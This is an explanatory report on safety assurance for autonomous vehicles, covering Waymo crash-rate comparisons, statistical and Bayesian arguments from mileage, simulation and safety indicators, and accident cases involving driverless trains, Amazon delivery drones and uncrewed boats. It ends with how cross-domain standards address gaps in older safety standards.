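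A company can tell which city it is in by using a rule that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the share of events so far whose kind has appeared only once. After ten million miles, that share would be about 90% in the second city and close to zero in the first. The share depends on how finely engineers divide events into kinds, but a regulator could still learn a lot by asking for it.

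Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a rare hazard can be a new combination of ordinary things. A car that stops at a stop sign while a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole should go once the pedestrian has crossed. If a construction worker is holding up the same sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. Training images may include many signs, poles and people without showing this difference. Koopman also doubts that more training always fixes a fault, and the school bus violations that followed Waymo's update suggest that it doesn't.

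### Robotaxis against human drivers

The heavy tail is a strong argument against relying on repairs but a weaker one against counting crashes, because a fleet meets rare hazards about as often as they occur, and any harm they cause counts toward the total. Enough driving can show that total harm is low even if nobody can list the hazards.

Waymo is the only large American robotaxi operator that publishes the mileage needed for this comparison. The latest peer-reviewed study is by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues: *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates based on police reports and state mileage data. The largest difference was at intersections, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles was 96% lower, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo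 Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often don't tell the police about real crashes. The researchers therefore read reports of 736 incidents involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, and 64 of those incidents involved driverless Waymo cars.

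Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports the company's own data over a much longer distance, using a baseline the company chose. The table's intervals for Waymo's figures are calculated from its crash counts and do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Fewer crashes than human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% (87–99%) |
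| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, to December 2024 | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Same | Injury crashes | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo | 220.6 million, to March 2026 | Injury crashes | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | Same | Crashes with a serious injury or a death | 94% (82–99%) |

The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with the roughly 50 that human drivers would have had. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had reached 271 million miles and reported a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

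In 2018, Alexander and colleagues thought statistical techniques were "very unlikely" to give enough confidence in autonomous vehicles, because so much data would be needed. That was too pessimistic for injuries, since chance cannot explain reductions this large and the independent study also found a reduction, as the company's did.

The exact size of the reduction is less certain because it depends heavily on the human baseline. For San Francisco, Waymo's page puts the human rate at 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area. The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the gap probably comes from location. Weighting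 by location is reasonable because a taxi in a busy city centre faces more danger than a car in a suburb, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. Nearly half of its 64 crashes in the independent study involved a car with nobody inside. This can't explain most of the improvement, because crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off also fell by 82%, and airbags work in empty cars too.

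Critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo cites an insurance study that partly answers this. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because no public record shows how far they drive. Teoh and colleagues accept the ordinary human average as a useful baseline, but warn that beating it does not make a fleet "safe".

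An average can also hide a weakness. Teoh and colleagues found only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than for human drivers. The confidence interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher, so there were too few crashes to show whether Waymo did better or worse. More driving settled the question. With four times the mileage, Waymo counted nine cyclist injury crashes against an expected 56.

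### Is there enough mileage for a claim about deaths?

At the end of June 2026, Waymo was four million miles short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. It was driving more than four million miles a week, so it must have passed that figure in early July. Kalra and Paddock had expected existing fleets to need decades to drive such distances. They were right about the fleets of the time. Google's, for example, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

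Driving 275 million miles is sufficient evidence only if the fleet has had no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result.

How close the data are to supporting a claim about deaths depends on the human baseline. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. At that rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were in at most one, regardless of fault, the difference would be statistically significant, because a fleet no better than the human drivers would do that well less than 2% of the time. With two fatal crashes, the figure would be 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. Waymo has therefore driven enough miles that the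 data could support a claim about deaths, but a single crash could decide whether they do.

Even then, the record would not rule out very rare disasters. An event that happens on average once in a billion miles has only a 24% chance of happening in 271 million miles. If it later killed ten people at once, nothing in the earlier clean record would have indicated the danger.

All these calculations also treat each mile as an independent trial, which is wrong for a fault that affects a whole fleet. A power cut that stops hundreds of robotaxis is one event. For such events, a day of service in one city is a better unit. A company that ran in five cities for two years without a deadly mass stranding would have 3,650 city-days of evidence. However many miles its cars drove in that time, the upper limit would be 3 ÷ 3,650 per day, or one deadly stranding every 3.3 years in each city.

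### New software and old evidence

Strictly, a crash record applies only to the software that produced it. Waymo pools the results of all its versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. It notes that researchers do the same with automatic emergency braking, even across manufacturers. The results have also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% found at 220.6 million miles. That consistency should still count as some evidence when the code changes.

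But if the newest version is worse, that can take a long time to show up in a pooled record. Suppose a company releases new software every two weeks and drives eight million miles in that time. It should expect 31 injury crashes at the human rates on Waymo's page and about six at Waymo's own rate, so two weeks are enough to tell those rates apart. Over the same distance, human drivers would have fewer than two serious-injury crashes, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none 16% of the time, so the company would replace each version before it knew whether that version prevented serious injuries.

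A new city raises the same problem even if the software stays the same, since its streets may differ from those in the training data. Waymo had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. But average human drivers would also have none over that distance about 30% of the time. The 86% reduction in injury crashes of all kinds is much better evidence that the cars could drive safely in the new city.

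Conservative Bayesian inference combines a short driving record with other grounds for confidence. Before any driving, assessors state how confident they are that the software meets a demanding target. They might be 90% confident, for example, that its death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate. They don't have to specify how the rest of their belief is distributed, because the method assumes the least favourable arrangement. It assumes that software that meets the target only just does so, and that software that misses it is only just worse than a human driver and could therefore easily produce a clean record.

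Let θ be the initial confidence, *ε* the target rate, *p* the human rate and *n* the number of miles without a death. The confidence that the software is no worse than a human driver is then at least

θe^(−*εn*) ÷ [θe^(−*εn*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)].

With a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a target of a tenth of that, the distance needed to reach 95% confidence is:

| Initial confidence in the target | Miles without a death |
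|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Assessors who start with 90% confidence need about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance, and those who start with 50% need more than the full distance. The reduction comes entirely from the initial confidence, which has to come from hazard analysis, design reviews and earlier tests rather than from driving. If that work was poor, the initial 90% is unjustified, and so is the 95% that the formula derives from it.

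Assessors can carry confidence across an update in a similar way. Suppose they are 95% confident that the first version is no worse than a human driver, and 99% confident after each update that the new version is at least as safe as the last. In the worst case, the doubts add up. After a year of fortnightly updates, they total 5% + 26 × 1% = 31%, which leaves 69% confidence. New miles can restore some of that confidence, but to be 99% confident in an update, engineers need to know what it changed, and they often don't know this when a neural network has been retrained.

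### Miles in a simulator

A simulator can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. It also makes very long test distances practical. Driving 275 million miles at 25 mph takes 11 million hours, which about 1,250 computers running in real time could cover in a year. Before releasing each new version, a company can test it on the same simulated miles, including a replay of every past incident.

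Simulation results depend on how accurately the simulated world matches the real one. Someone has to program how drivers brake, how pedestrians step off a kerb and how a wet road reflects headlights. Ordinary behaviour is easy to check against recordings, but crashes come from unusual behaviour. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, report that models fitted to real driving data often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they misrepresent rare behaviour. They propose a formula with one or two parameters that fits this behaviour better. Even so, checking a simulator's death rate requires data on real deaths, so simulation does not remove the need for real-world evidence.

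Simulators are more convincing for narrower questions. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its own software for each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software would prevent many of the deaths that people now cause. The simulations did not test for deaths that only a robotaxi would cause, because the crashes came from human records, none of which involved a driver losing track of a pedestrian under the car.

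Engineers can randomly vary speed, lighting and traffic in a simulator and may find surprising combinations, but the simulator can't include a hazard that nobody thought to build into it. Choosing what to simulate is therefore a form of hazard analysis.

### Learning before somebody is hurt

Deaths and serious injuries are a poor basis for managing a fleet from week to week, because they are rare and come too late. Safety managers therefore use safety performance indicators, which are measurements of whether a claim in the safety case is still true. For the claim that cars stay out of deep water, the indicator could be the number of cars that enter it, with a limit of zero. The first Waymo stuck in a San Antonio flood would have breached that limit before the second ended up in a creek.

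An indicator can also count near misses. If a car brakes hard to avoid a cyclist 1,000 times for every cyclist it hits, a company can measure the rate of hard braking with about a thousandth of the driving it would need to measure the rate of collisions. But the ratio may change when the software does. A new version that brakes later and more precisely might have fewer hard stops and more collisions, and a manager who watched only the stops would think it was safer. The company therefore needs evidence, for each indicator, that it rises and falls with the harm it stands for.

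Outsiders depend on incident reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Teoh and colleagues found the data hard to use. They had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies sent updates and two companies sometimes reported the same crash. Nearly all the descriptions were partly redacted, and the rules do not require companies to report mileage. The researchers read every description, a method they call "unsustainable" as fleets grow. They recommend standard codes for damage and injuries, and mandatory reporting of mileage by month and place.

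In June 2025, NHTSA raised its reporting threshold for minor damage, bringing it closer to the threshold for human drivers. This makes crash rates easier to compare, but it also removes some of the scrapes that could be the first sign of a new fault. Crash statistics also largely omit obstruction. Waymo's figures, for example, leave out a stopped robotaxi that makes an ambulance wait behind it, unless somebody drives into the robotaxi.

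Koopman argues that companies should fix a rare hazard the first time they see it, even if it caused no harm, instead of waiting for an embarrassing news story. Airlines did not reach their present safety by waiting for crashes. Waymo likewise says that it uses a safety framework and a safety case to judge whether each release is ready, and crash data as a check afterwards.

Correcting faults after they appear works best when they recur quickly. A fleet that drives four million miles a week encounters a once-in-100-million-miles hazard about every 25 weeks. If the first encounter does no damage and nobody records it, the company will probably wait about six months for another chance to notice the hazard, and that second encounter may injure someone.

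## Which difficulties do road, rail, air and sea share?

Most of the accidents discussed so far happened on roads. The SASWG expects common approaches to work across domains because the underlying challenges look similar in each. Railways, aircraft and ships are a good test of this expectation because they differ in their accidents, their laws and who is considered to be in charge.

| | Road | Rail | Air | Sea |
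|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can get in the way | Anyone, at any time | Very little on a guarded line, much more at level crossings | Little at cruising height, much more near the ground | Any vessel, though operators can choose quiet waters |
| Whether stopping is safe | Often, but not in a fast lane | Usually, if signals protect the train and its brakes hold | Only after landing | Often, but a stopped boat drifts |
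| Time to react | Seconds | Seconds to notice a danger, up to a minute to stop | Seconds near the ground | Often minutes in open water, much less in a harbour |
| Who is in charge | A driver, if there is one | The driver, the signallers and the operating company | A pilot, who may be on the ground | A master, who may be ashore |
| If the connection fails | The car drives on alone or stops | The train usually stops | The aircraft must fly and land alone | The boat carries on alone or drifts |
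| How safety targets are set | Integrity levels and comparison with human drivers | Maximum rates of dangerous failure | Maximum rates of dangerous failure | Mostly case by case |

These are typical cases, with many exceptions. For example, a tram in a busy street runs on rails but meets the same pedestrians as a bus.

### Guarded tracks and open lines

The Docklands Light Railway fits the older standards well because barriers and signals remove most of the surprises. The software on a Docklands train decides only when to leave, how fast to go, where to stop and when to open the doors. Each decision depends on facts that the railway's equipment can supply, such as the position of the train ahead. Engineers can write down the right answer for every combination of these facts, trace each rule into the software and test it. If something fails, the train can safely stop, and a staff member on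 board can take over driving.

Because the barriers keep people off the line, a train is acceptable even if its perception software cannot detect a pedestrian. McDermid and colleagues contrast such railways with public roads and with factory floors that robots share with people, which are much more challenging environments.

Ordinary main lines are less tidy. They have level crossings, fallen trees, farm animals and people who climb fences, and the driver looks out for all of them. Replacing the driver there would require an obstacle detector, and the main difficulty is distance. A train travelling at 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres per second, that loses one metre per second of speed every second needs

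44.4² ÷ (2 × 1) ≈ 990 metres

to stop. A car at 50 km/h on a dry road needs about 14 metres once its brakes are on. The train's detector would have to recognise a person on the rails almost a kilometre away, possibly at night, and tell that person from someone standing harmlessly beside the track. On a bend it might have no view of the person at all. Engineers would probably use a machine-learned component for this, which brings back the problems of specification and coverage that such software has on the road.

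It is also hard to say how good the detector should be. Human drivers often see an obstacle too late to stop and can only sound the horn and reduce the impact speed. Matching them would be a modest target, but someone would first have to measure how much drivers contribute to safety by keeping watch, a measurement the older standards never required.

### A train that left in the wrong direction

Even on a guarded track, the designers of a driverless train have to replace some of the crew's work. On the evening of 1 June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Seaside Line left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021).

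The cause was a broken cable. One cable carried the signal for the motors to drive outbound, and another carried the signal to drive inbound. The outbound cable had probably been touching a steel edge since the train was built, and vibration gradually wore through its insulation. It broke during an outbound trip about an hour before the accident, but nobody noticed, because the motor controller kept to the last direction it had received when neither cable carried a signal. The train therefore finished its outbound trip normally and came back normally on the inbound cable. At the terminus, the railway's equipment signalled the train to go outbound again. The inbound cable went dead and the outbound cable was broken, so the controller drove the motors inbound, the last direction it had received.

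Several checks should have caught this:

| Check | Why it did not stop the train |
|---|---|
| Station equipment confirmed the direction before departure | It relied on a different cable, which selected the driving desk and was working |
| The train had a function to detect backward movement | The function worked only when the motors had a direction command |
| A protected section beyond the platform could trigger the emergency brake | The active antenna was at the other end of the train and probably reached the section only after the impact |

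The train hit the buffer at 25 km/h, eight seconds after it first moved, and the buffer could cope with only 10 km/h. A driver would probably have noticed almost at once that the platform was sliding past the wrong way. The Japan Transport Safety Board similarly says that people are expected to detect abnormal movement and stop the train when there is a crew, so the system as a whole has to do this when there isn't one. The function for detecting backward movement followed a general specification for ordinary trains, where it is meant to catch a train rolling back on a slope, and nobody had adapted it to a train with no crew.

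The Yokohama crash differs from the flooded road in San Antonio because a cable had broken. An FMEA that included the cable and the controller's memory could have found that, if the cable broke, the controller would keep the last direction and the train would leave its terminus backwards. The Board notes that Japanese railways had seldom used fault trees or FMEA for domestic trains, and it recommends such systematic analysis. The crash is therefore rather good evidence for using established methods, and it does little to show that they fail for autonomous systems.

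Applying them would still have taken some effort. The controller's specification mentioned the memory but did not cover what would happen if the motors received an order to move while both cables were dead. The railway thought the train's manufacturer was leading the design of the whole system. The manufacturer said it could not understand all the functions of the automatic operation equipment, and that suppliers had kept some details secret. Both halves of the arrangement had good records elsewhere, and the danger came from combining them. The line's older trains had similar wiring but no memory, and ordinary trains normally could not receive an order to move unless a direction was set.

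The designers had no warning from operating experience either. The train had covered about 522,000 kilometres since 2013, and they knew of no driverless train that had ever run backwards.

### An aircraft has to land

A train in trouble can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it finds somewhere to land, so its fallback is itself a difficult task. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, which can weigh up to 82 pounds, is an example. When a failure occurs, the drone switches from forward to vertical flight and scans its surroundings for a clear spot, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Amazon calls this a "safe contingent landing" and rehearses it with fog and blocked landing areas.

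One such rehearsal ended in a crash in Oregon on 21 February 2025. The test team put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the MK30 as it hovered there. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as the MK30's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no mechanical failure or malfunction before the accident.

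The drone avoided one object by descending onto another. A test with only the cart or only the other drone might not have revealed this, so the team deserves credit for combining them. The climb afterwards is harder to explain, because the NTSB's short account gives no reason for it. The NTSB did not visit the site and based its account on what the operator reported.

NTSB's classification of the accident is also awkward. One of its two findings is "Aircraft control - Pilot", listed under "Personnel issues", although the pilot was on the ground and NTSB itself describes the drone detecting the other aircraft and descending. The categories presumably date from a time when a person was always flying the aircraft. An analyst searching the records for harmful decisions by software could easily overlook this accident.

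Two MK30s had crashed in December 2024 for a different reason. They cut power to their propellers four minutes apart, at heights of 217 and 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which cites NTSB documents seen by Bloomberg, faulty readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, made the drones' software register a landing. A software update had made the sensors more prone to false readings in rain.

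Turning off the propellers is correct on the ground but about the worst thing to do in the air. Ignoring air resistance, an object falling from 217 feet hits the ground in less than four seconds, at roughly 80 mph. No remote pilot could have diagnosed the fault and restarted the propellers in that time. In STPA terms, the controller gave an order that suited its incorrect process model.

An earlier model, the MK27, had metal switches underneath that closed when it touched the ground. Its software confirmed a landing only when two of three sensors agreed, according to a Bloomberg source quoted in Futurism's *Droning On*. An Amazon spokesperson told the Post, as DroneDJ (2025) reports, that it was misleading to assume the old arrangement would have prevented the crashes, and that the company had since added "multiple sensor inputs". Amazon may have a point. Two switches would outvote a lidar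 that gave a false reading in rain, but two lidars with the same false reading would outvote a working switch. Still, a sensor that works by touch is a sensible check on one that works by light, because rain is unlikely to cause the same error in both.

The two crashes were a small common-cause failure, in which the same update and the same spell of rain brought down two aircraft. In October 2025, two other MK30s hit a single crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The second drone struck while the crane operator was still investigating the first impact, according to the NTSB's preliminary reports as described by Flying. A human pilot who heard that somebody had just hit a crane would stay away from it. Whatever caused the first collision, the second shows that a fleet needs a quick way to warn or ground its other aircraft.

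The fallback sometimes works. In Waco, Texas, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it took off from a customer's garden and then made a safe contingent landing, according to Flying. The damage was minor and the NTSB understandably chose not to investigate, so outsiders have better accounts of failed landings than of successful ones.

### Lookouts and good seamanship

The international collision regulations for ships (COLREGs) require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and other suitable means. They also expect mariners to take the precautions of ordinary seamanship, and to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. These duties are much harder to turn into software requirements than a speed limit is. A programmer can encode which of two crossing vessels gives way, but good seamanship includes any precaution a competent mariner would think to take.

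Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers. The first handles immediate reactions, the second applies explicit rules, and the third reasons from broader principles when the rules do not settle the matter. They illustrate the framework with examples from seven domains. On a ship, the first layer would hold the course, the second would give way to other vessels, and the third would deal with a fishing boat that ignores the rules. The division helps because engineers can verify the first two layers with fairly conventional methods, although somebody must still say what good seamanship requires of the third.

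People find the lookout duty difficult too. *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, published by the confidential reporting programme CHIRP, describes a boat carrying wind farm workers whose crew, heading into the glare of the sun, did not see a low-lying uncrewed vessel ahead and ran into it. The uncrewed vessel sank immediately, and the other boat reached port needing major repairs.

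CHIRP concluded that environmental factors such as the glare were probably the main cause. The crew also played a part, because they seem to have relied on their eyes and made little use of radar or AIS, the radio system that ships use to broadcast their positions. That seems fair, but the duty to keep a lookout applied to both vessels, and CHIRP does not say whether the uncrewed one detected the danger or tried to avoid it. The uncrewed vessel may also have been harder to see, because a boat with nobody on board needs no wheelhouse. At 25 knots, a crew that first notices a low boat 300 metres ahead has about 23 seconds to avoid it, so crews do not always have minutes to react, even in open water.

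Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch has been examining a collision between the crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* and the uncrewed *X-18* in a North Sea wind farm on 19 September 2025, according to Riviera. CHIRP leaves names out of its reports, so the collision it described may or may not be the same one.

In one harbour near miss, an uncrewed vessel and its support boat left a fuelling jetty and were surrounded by incoming yachts. The yachts were in plain view, but neither vessel had room to manoeuvre safely. Staying at the jetty would have been the safest decision, because stopping is much harder among other vessels than before departure. CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number* advises seafarers to delay departure if the situation is unclear.

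CHIRP also says that the operator of such a vessel must formally nominate a master and a remote operator, who are usually ashore. One person can hold both roles on a small vessel. A master can command several vessels at a time, but a remote operator can control only one. Waymo has about one remote assistance agent for every 43 cars. The two ratios are not really comparable, because the maritime operator controls the vessel, while Waymo's agents only give advice. Requiring one operator per vehicle would make most robotaxi services uneconomic, and nearly all remotely controlled boats would have nobody controlling them if they were staffed at Waymo's ratio.

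Remote operators also lack information that a crew on board gets without trying. Thieme and colleagues report that operators ashore may miss what they would have sensed on the ship. This presumably includes changes in the engine's vibration or the ship's roll.

### What happens after the first failure

An accident from each domain follows a similar pattern, in which something goes wrong, a vehicle comes to rest, and the worst or most puzzling part happens afterwards.

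| Domain | First event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Road | A robotaxi struck a pedestrian and stopped | It pulled over with the person underneath |
| Rail | An ore train in Western Australia broke down | The train sent to recover it ran into it |
| Air | A delivery drone hit a cart and came to rest | It took off again and crashed |
| Sea | A drone boat stalled during a US Navy test | Another drone boat ran into it |

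The railway collision happened in May 2024 on a private line of the mining company Rio Tinto. Reuters' *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia* (2024) reports that an autonomous train hit stationary loaded wagons, affecting 22 of them, and that nobody was hurt. The regulator said the moving train was a "recovery train", according to *Autonomous ore train involved in collision in Australia* (2024). Signals normally keep trains well apart, but a recovery train has to approach the one it is rescuing, so the usual protection cannot fully apply. This may have caused the collision. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) decided not to follow up the accident, but the rail regulator was still investigating, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. The cause is therefore much less certain than in Yokohama.

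In the Navy's test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled, and officials were trying to fix a software problem on it when a second boat struck its side and vaulted over the deck, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn. The Maritime Executive (2025) describes video of the first boat adrift. Although the boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea, their collision is weak evidence for the predicted accidents between separately designed systems, because one boat had already failed.

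A vehicle that stops in an emergency also has to stay stopped. In November 2018, a connector came apart on a BHP ore train in Western Australia and cut communications between its front and rear. The emergency brake stopped the train automatically, but on a downhill slope. ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* reports that the train later ran away and the railway deliberately derailed it, which destroyed two locomotives, 245 ore cars and two kilometres of track. This train had a driver, so the accident is not evidence about driverless operation as such, but it shows that a stopped train can still be unsafe, even though stopping is usually the best response on a railway.

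This pattern may arise because designers concentrate on preventing the first event, and many of their assumptions no longer hold once it has happened. Sensors may be damaged, people may approach the vehicle, and another vehicle may have to come closer than the rules normally allow. A human crew copes by getting out and looking. Four accidents chosen from four domains cannot show how common this problem is, but they suggest that every hazard analysis should cover what the system will do in the minutes after it has hit something or stopped unexpectedly.

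What a vehicle should do once it has stopped will differ by domain. A drone that has hit something and is resting on the ground should probably stay there until a person has inspected it. A train needs brakes that hold for as long as it stands on a slope, and a boat may need power to remain in one place. On a street, the right response depends on whether anyone is under the car and who is waiting behind it. One stop can also affect two domains. Thieme and colleagues recount that in September 2022, a robotaxi halted on streetcar tracks in San Francisco and held up 140 rail passengers for seven minutes until an employee moved it.

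### What the cross-domain groups agree on

Since 2019, specialists from different industries have compared such problems at the invitation-only International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety (IWASS). *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues, 2023) summarises a meeting of 39 people from 30 organisations. The participants considered railways more structured than roads, and thought that ships could be confined to areas where the operator has some understanding of the unknowns. They also concluded that a system may have no single safe state to fall back on, because the safest state depends on the situation and on which parts still work.

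That fits the accidents well. The participants' main remedy was a safety envelope, which keeps the system within conditions that engineers have tested and intervenes when the system reaches the limits of those conditions. Correa-Jullian and colleagues rightly add that engineers must also find out how the system behaves after it has left the envelope or partly failed.

Fisher and colleagues surveyed standards from several domains and found that most said little, if anything, about autonomy or uncertainty. In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) similarly say that traditional approaches to ship safety either assume predictable, repeatable systems or rely heavily on human operators to reduce risk. Similar assumptions, that behaviour can be specified and that a competent person is in charge, cause trouble on the road.

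This agreement is encouraging for the SASWG, but the groups are not independent. Barker and colleagues draw on the SCSC's guidance and on work from York, and the 2023 workshop's invited speakers included Adler, who had already argued that conventional software measures do not carry over to autonomous systems. Workshop proceedings also record expert opinion, which is much more useful for finding problems than for measuring them.

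### Safety targets that do not travel

European railway rules accept a technical system whose failure could directly cause a catastrophe affecting many people if such a failure is expected no more than once in a billion operating hours. Aviation uses the same figure per flight hour. Both targets concern failures, so a designer could meet them for every component and still have a vehicle that makes bad decisions. The drone that descended onto a cart, for example, had not malfunctioned.

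The alternative is to compare an autonomous system with the human-operated one it replaces. Participants in the 2022 workshop saw several problems with this. Thieme and colleagues point out that a new system might have fewer everyday accidents but a greater potential for catastrophe. Matching current safety may also be too modest a goal for a technology that could do much better. The human baseline is clearer in some jobs than others. Highly trained operators who follow procedures, as in a nuclear power plant, behave fairly consistently, whereas car drivers differ by age, experience and country.

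Roads at least have plenty of data. Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles are enough to show fewer injuries than human drivers cause, but most other autonomous systems have nothing comparable. The MK30 that hit the cart had flown for 75 hours in total. Suppose that 1,000 such drones each flew for 75 hours without a crash. By the same rule of three that applies to cars, the upper limit on their crash rate would be

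3 ÷ 75,000 hours = 1 crash in 25,000 hours.

That is 40,000 times the aviation target for catastrophic failures. The target is for airliners full of passengers, so a small drone flying over fields may not need to meet it. Even so, a method that now gives useful results for robotaxis would take far longer to do so for a small fleet of aircraft or boats.

### Which methods have moved

The clearest examples of transfer between sectors come from WMG, University of Warwick's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems*, which describes progress on a concept that the university launched with 38 organisations in 2023. The main idea taken from road transport is the operational design domain (ODD). In 2020 the British Standards Institution published a list of categories for describing a car's ODD, which it later drew on for an aviation equivalent, BSI Flex 1904. Maritime groups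 have also adopted the idea.

WMG reports that lessons from aviation are also shaping automated driving, through more detailed requirements for safety management systems and guidance on how to establish that a simulator is good enough to provide evidence. Both seem sensible to borrow, since airlines have long investigated small problems before they become accidents, and pilots have trained in simulators for decades.

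| Method | Moved from | Moved to | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Road | Air and sea | The list of conditions, and at sea the place of human control |
| Safety management systems | Air | Road | Detailed requirements still under development |
| Rules for qualifying simulators | Air | Road | Guidance still under development |
| Guidance on AI in functional safety (TR 5469) | General industry | Sea | A worked example for collision avoidance |

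As the first row shows, the ODD transfers only partly between sectors. An ODD for a car might list road types, speeds and snow, while one for a drone needs wind, airspace and obstacles near the ground. The form is the same, but nearly every entry is different. At sea, the form had to change too. Thieme and colleagues explain that the maritime version, the "operational envelope", was inspired by the ODD but also covers operation under human control. This change makes sense for vessels that may switch between automatic and remote control several times on one voyage.

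Barker and colleagues borrow more directly, keeping the hazard analysis and safety targets of IEC 61508 and using TR 5469 to change how engineers build and verify the AI components. Their example is a collision avoidance system. This approach could give maritime regulators more consistent evidence than they have had from case-by-case approvals. But the difficulty in San Antonio arose earlier in development, when somebody had to decide what the car should do about deep water. Ship developers who improve verification but not the search for hazards could end up with the same weakness. Barker and colleagues describe their approach as a complement to STPA, which would help if developers used both.

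Progress on shared vocabulary has been slower. A common scale of autonomy for all four domains looks unlikely, because shipping alone has several. The International Maritime Organization uses four degrees, the British defence maritime regulator uses six levels of control, and the classification society Lloyd's Register uses seven levels of autonomy.

National law can also block a transfer. A car approved in one country can stay there, but cargo ships cross borders, and Thieme and colleagues warn that a country may not accept a vessel built to an international recommendation that the country has not adopted. Regulators differ in how they learn about new systems. Britain's rail regulator gets involved early in projects, and the Norwegian Maritime Authority has joined several, while some other authorities stay out to remain impartial.

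The SASWG's claim holds up well for methods of working but poorly for specific remedies. Engineers in every domain can define operating limits, search for hazards, write a safety case and monitor the system in service. They cannot assume that a safe response in one domain will be safe in another, or that one ratio of staff to vehicles will suit all of them. The evidence for successful transfer is also weaker than WMG's optimistic account might suggest. The university promotes the cross-domain approach it reports on, and its "land" work covers roads but not railways. The achievements it lists are standards, workshops and a new law, and nobody has yet shown that borrowing a method from another domain prevented an accident.

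The longest-used remedy is the railway barrier, which keeps people out of the vehicle's way so that it never has to recognise them. Correa-Jullian and colleagues suggest the possibility of dedicated lanes for autonomous cars, and a ship's operator can do something similar by choosing empty waters. Each measure makes the safety argument much easier but excludes many of the places where people wanted an autonomous vehicle to go.

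## How far do standards written for autonomy close the gaps?

On most streets nobody can fence people off from vehicles, so standards bodies, universities and governments have written new documents for machines that share space with people. These documents address four gaps in the older standards: missing requirements, components that learn from data, the lack of an operator, and changes after release. They mostly require developers to deal with each gap explicitly, but rarely specify how much evidence is enough.

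### Requirements that nobody wrote

ISO 21448 is the main automotive standard for addressing missing requirements, such as a rule that a car should stop for deep water. Under it, engineers search for dangerous scenarios until they judge the remaining risk reasonable.

Koopman and Widen point out that the procedure depends on developers finding enough of the scenarios before release, which may be impossible if much of the risk comes from a huge number of rare hazards. They also note that it keeps ISO 26262's definitions of safety and risk and generally assumes that harm comes from crashes rather than, for example, from a vehicle blocking an ambulance.

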